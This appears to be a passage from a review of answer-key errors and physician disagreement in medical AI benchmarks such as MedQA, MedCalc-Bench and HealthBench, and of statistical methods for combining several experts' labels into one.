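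The auditors call 27.3% a minimum because it treats the 160 questions on which the runs did not agree as correct. If all of those were wrong, the rate would be 42.6%. But the 5% threshold counts some small differences as errors. Many medical scores are small whole numbers, so a score of 3 instead of 4 differs by 25%. In the third phase, the auditors accepted a one-point difference on such scores, and under that rule some of the 220 might not count as errors.

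In the third phase, three physicians on the team calculated the scores for 50 questions, usually without seeing either the original or the new answer. They agreed with the new answer on 37 questions (74%) and with the original on 10 (20%). On at least three questions, the physician's answer matched neither.

The auditors chose these 50 cases from those where the old and new answers differed most, counting "not available" against a number as the largest possible difference, so the 20% does not measure the accuracy of MedCalc-Bench. The two answers agreed on 601 of the 887 questions, and the original is presumably right much more often on those. The 50 cases show only which of two conflicting answers a physician is more likely to support.

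Each of the 50 cases also had only one physician, so any mistake in that physician's calculation is treated as the correct answer. Many of the disagreements involved notes that left out a required value or an important qualifier, and two careful physicians could easily handle such a note differently.

The five runs share a model and a prompt, so they aren't independent opinions either. If Gemini gets a scoring rule wrong, it will probably do so in most of the runs, and the vote won't correct the error. The first two phases produced similar totals, which suggests that the result doesn't depend much on the exact instructions. But the same model did both phases, so they could share errors too, and similar totals can include different questions.

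Even so, the original release had a serious problem. If physicians rejected only half of the 286 answers that the second phase called into question, 14% of the test set's answers would still be wrong. The errors also matter for training. A small model that the auditors trained on the new answers agreed with the physicians more often than one trained on the originals.

*ClinicalBench* (2026) had even more faulty answers. Its questions are about patients' records across several hospital admissions, and language-processing software derived the reference answers from those records. One emergency physician reviewed the answers, producing 241 review records. The physician found 44% of the answers fully correct, 29.5% wrong and 19.5% in need of revision.

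The errors depended on the type of question. None of the answers about changes in treatment were fully correct, because the software had confused drugs ordered in hospital with drugs prescribed at discharge. On questions about past conditions, 56.7% of the answers were wrong. The software treated "history of" a condition as meaning the condition was gone, but a doctor may write "history of diabetes" about a patient who still has it. A single reviewer can find systematic errors like these because the same mistake recurs across answers.

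### Checking questions against their source

MMLU is a general-knowledge benchmark with 57 subjects, including several medical ones. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), 14 annotators checked 100 random questions from each subject. They first decided whether the question and its options were clear, then whether exactly one option was right, and finally whether that option matched the answer key. They also compared each question with the textbook or exam it came from when they could find it.

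In Virology, 57% of the questions had some fault. Nearly a third had a wrong answer key, and about one in seven was unclear. One of the wrong keys gave sending the American army to West Africa as the way to prevent Ebola outbreaks. Many of the wrong keys were for easy questions, such as one on the description of a pandemic, so the compilers probably introduced the errors while copying from a textbook.

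The 57% comes from only 100 questions, so its margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. The annotators also sometimes disagreed about which questions were faulty. When three of them judged the same Virology questions, their kappa on whether a question had an error was 0.67. It was 1.0 for Formal Logic, where it is easier to judge whether a question is sound than it is in medicine.

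Virology is also an extreme case. Gema and colleagues list Human Aging among the MMLU subjects with faults in more than 10% of their questions, but they list none of the broad clinical subjects, such as professional medicine. They estimate that 6.49% of questions in MMLU as a whole are faulty. This is lower than the unweighted average of more than 9% for the questions they checked, because the worst subjects make up a smaller share of the full benchmark than of the sample.

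Comparing a question with its source textbook is a good way to catch copying errors and takes little medical judgement. It can't reveal a mistake in the textbook or an answer that has become outdated since the textbook was published.

Gema and colleagues also tested whether the models of the time could find the faulty questions. The best, Claude 3 Opus, caught about 84% of the errors when it could consult retrieved passages, but it raised so many false alarms that people would still have had to check most of what it flagged. The MedCalc-Bench auditors had a newer model and an easier kind of question, since a published formula determines most scores once the values are known.

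### One physician reads a sample

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 30 medical benchmarks. For this work, one practising physician read samples from MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and CareQA, another set of exam questions. The physician judged whether each question was clear and contained enough information, and whether the answers were correct and appropriate.

People without medical training can spot some of the faults. A MedMCQA question about the right blade angle for scaling teeth has only the letters A, B, C and D as options, presumably because they once referred to a picture. Another, about when "blockers" are indicated, has probably lost the word "beta". A third, about the concentration of an eye drop, has four numbers without units as options. In a MedQA question, a 63-year-old man has chest pain, low blood pressure and a fast, irregular pulse, and the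 next step in his care depends on an ECG that is missing.

Other objections are matters of medical opinion. In one CareQA question, a diabetic man has a fever and a large, painful swelling with dead skin near the anus. The physician accepted surgical drainage as correct but noted that the patient should also get antibiotics. A second physician might not have objected, because the question asks only for the treatment of choice.

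The PubMedQA examples include "Do a critical analysis of secondary overtriage to a Level I trauma center?", which is not a question. It looks like it comes from the part of PubMedQA that a program generated by putting words like "do" or "is" in front of article titles. Models are usually tested on a different, expert-labelled part, so this example is little evidence about the quality of those scores.

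Warner and colleagues give no error rate, but their examples are a useful list of problems to look for. Their review also shows that questions with missing images were still in use two years after Google's physicians had found them.

### Why the rates cannot be averaged

| Benchmark | Questions checked | Who decided | Result | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | All 1,273 | At least three physicians, unanimous vote | 2.9% wrong key, 3.8% lacking information, 0.7% ambiguous | Wrong keys to which a physician deferred |
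| MedCalc-Bench | All 1,047 | Five runs of one model | At least 27.3% wrong or impossible to compute | Scoring rules that the model always misreads |
| MedCalc-Bench | 50 with the largest differences | One physician per question | 80% of original answers in conflict with the physician | Errors common to the old and new answers |
| MMLU Virology | 100 at random | Annotators, with the source where available | 57% with some fault | Errors in the source, outdated facts |
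| ClinicalBench | 241 review records | One physician | 29.5% wrong, 19.5% in need of revision | The physician's own mistakes |

The four rates of 2.9%, 27.3%, 57% and 29.5% count different things, and their average of about 29% doesn't describe any of the benchmarks. The 57% for Virology includes unclear questions, while the 2.9% for MedQA covers only wrong reference answers. MedQA's combined rate of 7.4% would be a fairer comparison with Virology's 57%.

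Auditors can also define the same kind of fault differently. Freyer and colleagues flagged 108 MedQA questions (8.5% of the test) for possibly missing images, while Google's physicians found that 3.8% lacked information. The two figures are compatible because a question can mention a photograph and still describe in words everything the photograph would show.

The number of reviewers also has a large effect on the measured error rate. On MedQA, a single physician would have rejected 10–15% of the keys, while the unanimous committees rejected 2.9%. The 29.5% for ClinicalBench comes from a single physician. A unanimous panel of three would probably have rejected fewer answers, but hardly as few as 3%, because many of the errors were plain misreadings of the record.

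The choice of questions can matter even more. The physicians' answers conflicted with 80% of the original MedCalc-Bench answers they checked because the auditors had sent them the most suspicious cases. Similarly, most of Nananukul and Kejriwal's models agreed on an answer other than the key for 94 questions. Physicians who reviewed only those would probably find many wrong keys, but the result could not be applied to the other 2,982 questions. Only an audit of all the questions, or of a random sample, gives an error rate for the whole benchmark.

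To get comparable rates, an auditor would have to use the same procedure for every benchmark. The auditor would draw a random sample from each one and assign several physicians to each question, with specialists for specialist topics. The physicians would answer with reference works at hand before seeing the key, then give a reason for any change. At Google's average of 255 seconds per question, three physicians would need about 21 hours in total for 100 questions, plus time to look things up.

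Until someone does this, each rate is best applied only to the benchmark and version it was measured on. MedQA's 2.9% is no guide to the rate in MedMCQA, because different people wrote and copied the questions, although both benchmarks consist of exam questions. The 27% for MedCalc-Bench applies to the first release, and its makers have since begun to publish updated versions.

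## How much do physicians disagree, and about what?

Two physicians who check the same AI answer against the same criterion disagree roughly a quarter of the time. In the HealthBench grading data, they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. For *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan and had pairs of physicians grade model responses to them. The pairs disagreed on 24.4% of 911 criteria.

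Some of that agreement is due to chance. Physicians in the HealthBench data chose "met" 77% of the time. Two graders who assigned labels at random in that proportion would agree on about 65% of cases (0.77² + 0.23²), so the observed agreement of 77.5% gives a kappa of about 0.36. Hisada and colleagues report a kappa of 0.51 with slightly lower raw agreement. Their figures imply about 50% chance agreement, so "met" and "not met" were about equally common. As with the veterinary eye specialists, the mix of labels accounts for much of the difference between the two kappas.

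The Japanese reviewers agreed far more often about the criteria themselves. Their overall agreement was 93.7%, almost entirely because both approved 955 of the 1,020 criteria without changes. At least one reviewer objected to each of the other 65, and the percentages imply that both gave the same rating to only about one of those. Physicians who review a finished text can therefore have high overall agreement even when they notice different faults.

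### Splitting up the variance

Borgohain and Mariathas used a variance decomposition to divide the variation in physicians' verdicts, coded 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met", among the factors associated with it. The physician's share measures how much physicians differ in strictness, and the criterion's share measures how much criteria differ in how easy they are to meet. The variation that neither factor explains is left at the level of the individual case.

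| Source of variance | Share | Typical range of "met" verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% | 69% for a strict physician, 82% for a lenient one |
| Rubric criterion | 15.8% | 59% for a hard criterion, 93% for an easy one |
| Single case (remainder) | 81.8% | – |

The ranges run from one standard deviation below the average of 76% to one above it.

It is easy to misread the 81.8% as the amount of disagreement. It also includes differences that both physicians see, for example when one response recommends an ambulance and another forgets to. A rough calculation separates the two. When two physicians grade a case, the variance between them is half the average squared difference between their labels. The squared difference is 1 for a split and 0 otherwise, so:

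variance between graders = 0.225 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.11

The total variance is 0.18, so about 62% of it is disagreement between physicians who graded the same case. After subtracting the 2.4% for strictness, this disagreement accounts for at most 60 of the 81.8 percentage points. The other 20 or more are differences between responses on which the graders agree.

Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), in *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, name these parts with terms from a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Level noise is a difference in people's average judgements, and pattern noise is a difference in how they respond to particular cases. Occasion noise is the part of pattern noise that comes from passing influences, such as tiredness. *Precision in the Face of Noise* gives examples from radiotherapy. An oncologist who always outlines a larger target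 area than a colleague adds level noise, and one who does so only for certain tumours adds pattern noise.

In HealthBench, level noise (differences in graders' overall strictness) is the 2.4%, so replacing the strictest and most lenient graders would do little to reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual grading patterns, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

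The criterion clearly affects whether a response passes, but it explains only 3.6–6.9% of the variance in whether physicians split. Physicians split somewhat more often on criteria that call for a value judgement than on factual ones, though this effect was also small. Some of the criterion's 15.8% share may itself be disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for how each physician reads a given criterion, it took up about half of that share. For instance, one physician might accept "seek urgent care" as an emergency referral, while another requires the word "ambulance".

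They also tried to predict from the text where physicians would disagree. A model that used features such as length and wording reached an AUROC of 0.58, and models that used a numerical representation of the whole text did no better than guessing. Benchmark makers therefore can't yet rely on such models to identify contested cases in advance.

### Borderline answers and missing information

Physicians disagree least about clearly good answers and most about middling ones. Borgohain and Mariathas measured an answer's quality by its share of "met" verdicts. Physicians split on 1.9% of cases where that share was above 94% and on 38.5% where it was below half. The fitted curve for disagreement peaks at middling quality and falls toward both ends.

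Part of the link between response quality and disagreement is arithmetic. If every physician has a 90% chance of marking a response "met", two of them will split 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. If the chance is 50%, they will split half the time. Quality and disagreement were also measured from the same labels. When Borgohain and Mariathas left each case's own labels out of the quality measure, quality explained 3.0% of the variance in disagreement instead of 8.3%.

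They also used tags that HealthBench's physicians had given to some of the conversations in a separate process. A conversation was tagged as having reducible uncertainty if it lacked context or its phrasing was unclear, so that more information would help. It was tagged as having irreducible uncertainty if medicine has no settled answer.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split | Odds ratio |
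|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds of a split are the share of cases with a split divided by the share without one. They are about 2.55 times as high for cases with reducible uncertainty (0.280 ÷ 0.720 = 0.39) as for cases with none (0.132 ÷ 0.868 = 0.15). Physicians also split more often on cases tagged as lacking enough context (35.3%) than on those tagged as having enough (25.8%).

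Real medical uncertainty made no difference, probably because these physicians were grading answers rather than choosing treatments. Two doctors who would treat a patient differently can still agree that the evidence is unsettled and that a response does or doesn't say so. The result therefore doesn't show that physicians agree about what to do when the evidence is weak. The estimate is also imprecise, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio of 0.82 to 1.25.

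### How much disagreement could better questions remove?

Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that filling in missing information is the most promising way to reduce disagreement, but they expect most of the disagreement to remain. The uncertainty tags explain only 3.4% of its variance.

The practical effect is larger than that percentage suggests. The 8,526 tagged cases contain about 1,640 splits. If physicians had split on 13.2% of the cases with reducible uncertainty, as they did where there was none, there would be about 500 fewer splits, a worthwhile reduction of roughly 30%. The rest would remain, including the splits on conversations in which the taggers saw no uncertainty at all.

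Even the 30% assumes that the missing information caused the extra splits. Conversations that leave out key facts also tend to have different criteria, such as whether the model asked for those facts, and physicians may find these harder to grade. Disagreement was highest, at 30.0%, in the group of HealthBench conversations that tests whether a model seeks context. An experiment could settle this by having physicians grade responses to each conversation with and without the missing facts, using the same criteria. The tags also cover only 29% of the cases, and physicians split more often on the rest (about 24%) than on the tagged ones (about 19%).

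Another problem is that nearly every case has only two graders, so a split could mean that one physician in ten disagrees with the others or that the profession is evenly divided. These situations call for different labels. A few more graders would probably produce a clear majority in the first situation but would only confirm the division in the second.

No physician graded the same case twice, so the data also can't separate lasting differences of opinion from verdicts that the same physician might later reverse. A clearer criterion might help with lasting differences, but dealing with careless or wavering verdicts takes more graders or a second look by the same one. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest, based on a study in which pathologists read the same slides twice, that such wavering could make up 20–40% of the case-level remainder.

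### The same biopsy, read twice

A pathologist examining a breast biopsy under a microscope may diagnose it as benign, invasive cancer or something in between. The in-between diagnoses include atypia, which means abnormal cells that raise the risk of cancer, and ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), which means cancer-like cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* describes a large American test in which 115 pathologists each read 60 slides from a set of 240 biopsies. Overall, their diagnoses agreed with those of a three-member expert panel 75.3% of the time.

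In a follow-up, 49 pathologists read their slides again at least nine months later.

| Diagnosis | Agreement with the panel | Same pathologist, two readings | Two different pathologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 92% | 89% |
| DCIS | 84% | 84% | 79% |
| Atypia | 48% | 53% | 43% |
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 84% | 77% |

For atypia, a pathologist's second reading matched the first only about half the time. Across the four diagnoses, pathologists disagreed with themselves 70–82% as often as they disagreed with one another, so most of the disagreement in this test would have occurred even if one pathologist had done all the readings. If physicians are as inconsistent when they grade AI answers, the guess of 20–40% is too low, but nobody has tested this.

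The panel is also a weak standard, because its three members agreed unanimously on only 75% of the biopsies before discussing them, and there is no evidence that their diagnoses predict patient outcomes better than those of the other pathologists. The researchers included far more atypia and DCIS than pathologists normally see and allowed only one slide per case, with no extra stains or second opinions, so overall agreement is probably higher in ordinary practice.

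An atypia diagnosis can be less reliable in practice than the 48% suggests. According to Medical Xpress' *Pathologists often disagree on breast biopsy results when diagnosing DCIS* (2016), an expert panel would downgrade half of all atypia diagnoses to benign, and 1 in 5 DCIS diagnoses to atypia or benign. Benign tissue is much more common than atypia in real biopsies, so even occasionally misreading it as atypia produces many mistaken diagnoses. A benchmark that takes its labels from routine pathology reports would include these mistakes.

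Radiologists also disagree when reading images. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), radiologists reviewed 1,000 chest X-rays. Their agreement (kappa) was only 0.484 for airspace opacity, a hazy area where something other than air fills part of the lung.

Surgeons also change their minds. Dlugos and colleagues describe a survey that gave surgeons 19 test cases and later repeated them. At least a fifth of the answers changed on 12 of the cases, and more than 90% of the surgeons agreed with one another on only five. Agreement was above 95% on eight of the survey's nine control cases, so the surgeons could answer consistently when the case was clear.

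### Two interviews with one patient

The field trials for DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, tested agreement under harder conditions than rereading a slide, because a patient may change between interviews. At 11 centres in the United States and Canada, two clinicians interviewed the same patient on separate occasions, without knowing any earlier diagnosis. They used their usual methods, and the trials did not exclude patients with several disorders.

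*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports usable results for 23 diagnoses. Kappa was 0.60 or higher for five of them, between 0.40 and 0.59 for nine, between 0.20 and 0.39 for six, and below 0.20 for three. It was 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 0.28 for major depression, one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry.

Many of these patients met the criteria for more than one disorder. One clinician might record PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol misuse, while another attributes all the symptoms to PTSD. They would agree on PTSD and disagree on the other three, even though both had noticed the same problems. A second interview can also reveal facts that the patient did not mention in the first.

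Agreement on the same diagnosis varied greatly between centres. Kappa for bipolar I disorder was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio, and for mild neurocognitive disorder it was 0.76 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.18 at UCLA. A single kappa for "psychiatrists diagnosing bipolar disorder" would hide this variation. HealthBench's 22.5% calls for the same caution, because each figure depends on the cases, the form and the people who took part.

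### Two oncologists and fifty treatment plans

A molecular tumour board is a group of specialists who choose cancer treatments based on the genetic changes in a tumour. *OpenMTB-Audit* (Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI systems can check proposed treatments, using 500 artificial lung cancer cases that each include a proposal. Each case is labelled "supported", "partially supported" (the drug suits the tumour, but an oncologist must first consider something about the patient), "unsupported" or "insufficient information".

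Two oncologists independently labelled 50 of the cases without seeing the benchmark's labels. They agreed on 34 (kappa = 0.553). Ashrafi and colleagues kept the other 16 as split decisions, so readers can still see why the oncologists disagreed.

In seven of the 16 disagreements, the case left out clinical information. The benchmark requires a performance status (a rating of how well a patient copes with daily life) and a record of earlier treatment. Oncologist A applied this rule strictly, while Oncologist B thought the genetic evidence was enough to judge the drug. Three more disagreements concerned crizotinib, a drug for tumours with a change in the ROS1 gene. It is officially approved but may not be the best choice, and the oncologists differed on whether that counts as full support. In another two, the patient was in poor general health. One oncologist considered how well patients tolerate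 the specific drug, and the other followed the rule that such cases need review.

The missing details in the seven cases fit the HealthBench finding about reducible uncertainty, and adding them would probably resolve some of those splits. But the oncologists also disagreed about whether the details were necessary, which is itself a medical opinion. More information about the patient would not settle the crizotinib cases, because the oncologists were in effect answering different questions. Specifying in the label definition whether "supported" means approved or best would help more.

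Oncologist A matched the benchmark on all 50 cases. Ashrafi and colleagues take this as support for their labels, but it shows only that another expert can apply the definitions consistently, not that the definitions match how oncologists normally decide. Oncologist B matched the benchmark on 19 of the 20 "unsupported" cases but only one of the ten with "insufficient information". The 68% agreement also can't be generalized to other oncologists, because Ashrafi and colleagues selected 30 of the 50 cases from those on which AI systems had disagreed.

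### Country, specialty and attitude to risk

Physicians in different countries can give different answers because they follow different rules. In one HealthBench conversation, a user from Brazil has acute chest pain, and the rubric requires a Brazilian emergency number and deducts points for failing to mention aspirin. Hisada and colleagues used an automatic grader to score a Japanese response that told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number. The response scored 0.51 on the translated rubric and 0.84 on the version for Japan. Of 54 responses by 18 models, none met the translated criterion on calling an ambulance, while 48 met the one written for Japan.

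Other changes were more medical. Japanese guidelines stage high blood pressure differently from American ones, and some drugs have different uses or ingredients. In all, 335 of the 1,022 criteria in the Japanese version needed country-specific changes. An earlier analysis by Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025), *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, used a language model to assess all 5,000 HealthBench conversations. The model rated 82.1% of the scenarios as directly applicable in Japan, but only 39.1% of the rubrics, and a rubric counted as needing adjustment even if most of its criteria were fine. Still, both results suggest that the questions apply across countries more often than the answers do. Much of this disagreement can be resolved simply by stating the country in the question and having local physicians write the reference answer.

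Differences in guidelines don't explain all the variation in treatment between countries. Dlugos and colleagues cite a European study of treatment for an enlarged prostate, in which plant-based remedies made up 0 to 40% of prescriptions, depending on the country, even though the disease was about equally common and the guidelines were similar.

The evidence on whether specialty affects disagreement is mixed. The HealthBench paper lists specialty and risk tolerance among the likely causes of disagreement, but Borgohain and Mariathas found no reliable difference between any two medical fields. Physicians split on 20.8% of family medicine cases and 24.1% of emergency cases. Whether a case fell within the grader's own specialty also made no difference, but this test was weak because the data are anonymous and the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician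 had graded.

Studies find that physicians differ in how they make clinical decisions. Among those that Dlugos and colleagues review, one found that surgeons were more certain of a breast cancer diagnosis than other doctors and less likely to order tests to see whether the cancer had spread. Another found that rheumatologists over 56 gave more weight to the risk of infection than younger colleagues did. A third found that some intensive care physicians ordered many interventions and others few, whatever the patient's prognosis.

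These habits may have little effect on HealthBench grading because much of the judgment has already been made when the criterion is written. A cautious physician and a bold one can agree that a response did not recommend the emergency department, even if they disagree about whether the patient needs to go. Their attitudes to risk matter more when they write the criteria and assign the points. Hisada and colleagues found a HealthBench rubric that gave 7 points for recommending that a medication be stopped and deducted 10 for the same advice, which they attribute to several physicians writing criteria that nobody reconciled. That advice therefore loses 3 points overall, even though at least one of the physicians apparently considered it right.

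## How can several expert opinions be combined, and should they be?

A benchmark maker who asks several physicians about the same answer usually needs a single label from them. The simplest method is to count votes. Statistical models give more weight to raters who seem more reliable. Some researchers think combining opinions discards useful information, so they score AI systems against the whole range of opinion instead.

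### Votes and adjudication

Suppose three physicians label an answer "right" or "wrong", each is correct 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is correct if all three are, or if exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If the benchmark maker accepts only unanimous labels, 98.5% of them are correct. But all three physicians agree on only 52% of answers, so almost half get no label. In real data, the unlabeled answers are usually the hard ones, and a benchmark without them is easier.

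Under adjudication, two physicians label every answer and a third decides where they differ. If all three are correct 80% of the time, the labels are as accurate as a majority vote (89.6%), and each answer takes an average of 2.32 ratings instead of three. An adjudicator who is correct 95% of the time raises the accuracy to 94.4%. She can't fix the 4% of answers on which both physicians made the same mistake, because she only sees answers on which they disagree.

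In a finished dataset, an adjudicated label usually looks the same as a unanimous one. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* that an adjudicator's verdict is just one more expert opinion, since another adjudicator might have decided differently. They also calculate how a narrow majority limits anyone's score. If 60% of experts favour the majority label on every question, another expert from the same group will match it about 60% of the time. That expert's chance of matching it on at least 80 of 100 questions is about 1 in 60,000.

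One study used 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labeled by majority vote. Three other radiologists and several AI models read the same images. The other radiologists matched the label 95% of the time when the original five had all agreed, but only 63% of the time when the five had split three to two.

How the models compared with radiologists also depended on how much the experts agreed. Elangovan and colleagues measured how well each detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, using F1, a score that combines the share of real findings caught with the share of reported findings that were real. On the unanimous X-rays, the radiologists scored 0.98 and two leading models scored more than 0.22 lower. On the three-to-two X-rays, the radiologists scored 0.72 and the models averaged 0.76. An overall score mixes these results, so Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting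 scores separately for each level of agreement.

The radiologists scored low on split X-rays because they often disagreed with a narrow majority. A CT scan might have proved the minority right, so the low scores don't show that the radiologists were guessing.

### Weighting raters by their error rates

A majority vote counts a careful specialist and a careless generalist equally. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate the raters' error rates and the true labels together, so votes can be weighted by each rater's accuracy even when no one knows the true labels in advance.

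*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes an example from anaesthesia. Anaesthetists read a standard form for each of 45 patients and rated the patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. One of them rated every form three times, several weeks apart.

The model gives each rater a table of error rates, with one row for each possible true label. This allows for different kinds of mistakes. For instance, a strict physician might reject 30% of right answers but accept only 2% of wrong ones. The computer usually starts from the majority votes and then alternates between two steps:

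1. It estimates the true labels. Using the current error rates, it calculates the probability of each possible label for each item.
2. It re-estimates the error rates. Using those probabilities, it counts how often each rater gave each answer when a given label was true, and how common each label is.

It repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing.

For the first step, take a question with two possible answers, A and B, that are equally likely beforehand. Two physicians who are each right 80% of the time choose A, and one who is right 95% of the time chooses B. If A is true, the first two are right and the third is wrong. If B is true, it is the other way round:

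odds of A to B = (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.05) : (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.032 : 0.038 = 16 : 19

The probability of A is 16 ÷ 35, or about 46%. B is slightly more likely, although two of the three physicians chose A.

In the second step, this question counts as 0.46 of a question whose answer is A and 0.54 of one whose answer is B. Each of the first two physicians therefore gets 0.46 of a correct answer and 0.54 of a mistake. Over many questions, a physician who usually sides with the more likely label gets a low estimated error rate.

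These estimates can be extreme when a physician has given few ratings. If a physician's five answers all seem to be right, the original method can estimate her accuracy at 100%. The first step then assumes she cannot make a mistake, and her vote overrules any number of colleagues with ordinary error rates. Pullin and colleagues prevent this by starting each rater with the equivalent of eight imaginary ratings, 60% of them correct. If the true labels were known, five correct answers out of five would then give an estimated accuracy of (4.8 + 5) ÷ 13, or about 75%.

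### When raters make the same mistakes

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that raters make their mistakes independently once the true label is fixed. But physicians who trained in the same hospital or learned the same outdated guideline will often be wrong about the same questions. The assumption is questionable even for the original data. The model treats one anaesthetist's three ratings of a form as three separate pieces of evidence, but someone who misjudges a form once may well misjudge it again.

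Suppose the two physicians who chose A always give the same answer, right or wrong. Their two votes then contain no more information than one, so the odds of A become (0.8 × 0.05) : (0.2 × 0.95), or 4 to 19, and the probability of A falls from 46% to 17%.

In practice the model would make a worse mistake, because it has to estimate the error rates from the votes. The identical pair wins every majority vote, so the model's first estimate is that both are 100% accurate. The third physician is right 95% of the time, but she agrees with the pair on only 77% of questions (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05), so her estimated accuracy is 77%. Repeating the steps doesn't help, because these estimates produce the same answers, which produce the same estimates again. The model ends up assigning a probability of 100% to the pair's answers, although a fifth of them are wrong.

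*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* tested dermatologists on magnified skin images that neural networks consistently misclassified. On ordinary control images, the dermatologists' agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.61 with the reference label and 0.456 with one another. On the difficult images, it was only 0.08 with the label but 0.275 with one another. The two kappas use slightly different formulas, but the pattern suggests that the dermatologists were partly making the same mistakes. Adding a neural network or more dermatologists with similar training to the panel would not correct those mistakes. Detecting them requires outside evidence, such as a biopsy, or raters with different training.

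### Keeping the probability as partial credit

Dawid and Skene's model produces a probability for each possible label, but researchers often keep only the most likely label. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) instead gives an answer credit equal to its probability. If an AI system answered A in the example above, it would get 1 point under a majority vote, 0 under the most likely label, and 0.46 under STABLEVAL. A system's score is its average credit.

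They wanted a ranking of AI systems that didn't depend much on which raters took part. To test this, they dropped some raters at random, ranked the systems again, and measured how much each system's rank varied.

| Dataset | Raters | Ratings per answer | Systems that changed rank | Rank variation, majority vote | Rank variation, STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot answers | 65 | 7.0 | 0 of 6 | 0.259 | 0.197 |
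| Abusive conversations | 8 | 3.3 | 0 of 2 | 0 | 0 |
| News summaries | 169 | 3.0 | 0 of 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Medical evidence summaries | 2 | 2.0 | 5 of 6 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

On the chatbot answers, one system's score rose from 0.478 to 0.622, but the order of the six systems stayed the same. The only medical dataset had the most changes in rank, but it is the weakest evidence because it has 39 summaries with two ratings each, and each system's score is based on only four to eight of them. STABLEVAL's ranking was also less stable than the majority vote's on this dataset.

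Bonagiri and colleagues also ran simulations, in which they knew the true labels. With three ratings per answer, STABLEVAL had a larger mean squared error than a majority vote (0.0057 compared with 0.0048), although they write that its errors were consistently smaller. It did better than a majority vote with five or more ratings. The most likely label from Dawid and Skene's model had the smallest error at every number of ratings. The result with three ratings matters for medicine because few benchmarks have more than three physicians per answer, and almost all the HealthBench cases have two. With so few ratings, a model can't estimate each rater's errors well.

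### Sampling the labels that experts might have chosen

In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) separate two reasons why a label may be uncertain. Annotation uncertainty comes from having too few or unreliable raters, and shrinks as good ratings accumulate. Inherent uncertainty comes from the case itself, such as a blurred photograph, and remains no matter how many experts look at it. When five experts split three to two, both kinds of uncertainty are high. If 1,000 dermatologists split 600 to 400, the majority opinion is clear but the case is still ambiguous.

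One study used photographs of skin problems, for which an AI system had to choose among 419 conditions. Dermatologists had given each photograph a differential diagnosis, which is a list of possible conditions, usually in order of likelihood. The standard way to combine these lists gives 1 point to the first condition, 1/2 to the second and 1/3 to the third, then adds up each condition's points across the lists and divides by the total for all conditions. One dermatologist listed haemangioma (a harmless growth of blood vessels), then melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer), then an ordinary mole. Another listed only melanoma. Melanoma therefore gets 1.5 of 2.83 points, or 53%, while haemangioma gets 35% and the mole gets 12%.

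Researchers would normally take the top condition as the label. Stutz and colleagues instead treated the percentages as an estimate and drew 1,000 slightly different sets of percentages around it. They scored the AI system against the top condition in each set and averaged the scores. The sets vary less the more the researcher trusts the dermatologists, and complete trust gives the standard evaluation. No one knows how much trust is right, so Stutz and colleagues tried a range of levels.

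The two lists above come from a photograph that six dermatologists assessed. When all six lists were combined, haemangioma and melanoma were so close that either could rank first. One AI system's three suggestions included haemangioma but not melanoma, and another's included both. If the label were "haemangioma", both systems would get full marks. With sampling, the first system's suggestions included the top condition in 52% of the sampled sets, compared with 99% for the second. A different statistical model for the lists gave 70% and 100%, so the method of combining opinions also affects the score.

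The top condition was clearly uncertain in at least a quarter of the dataset's cases. At a medium level of trust, one system's accuracy differed by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable sets. The standard evaluation usually gave higher scores than sampling did. Stutz and colleagues then required a system's top two or three conditions to match the dermatologists' top two or three exactly. Scores fell sharply, and the four systems ranked differently. This test is harsh because one wrong condition in third place counts as complete failure. But it shows that the systems were much worse at the less likely diagnoses.

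Sampling also works for simple votes, as in the committees of three that Saab and colleagues drew from the MedQA physicians. If five physicians split three to two in favour of A, A wins in about 65% of such committees. But sampling can only reuse opinions already collected. If a question has two raters and both chose A, every committee will choose A, even if half the profession would have chosen B.

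### Soft versions of standard metrics

A simpler approach is to use the share of experts who gave each answer as the label. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, point out that a majority vote gives an image the same label whether six of ten experts call it positive or all ten do. They use "soft" metrics, which accept labels such as 0.6.

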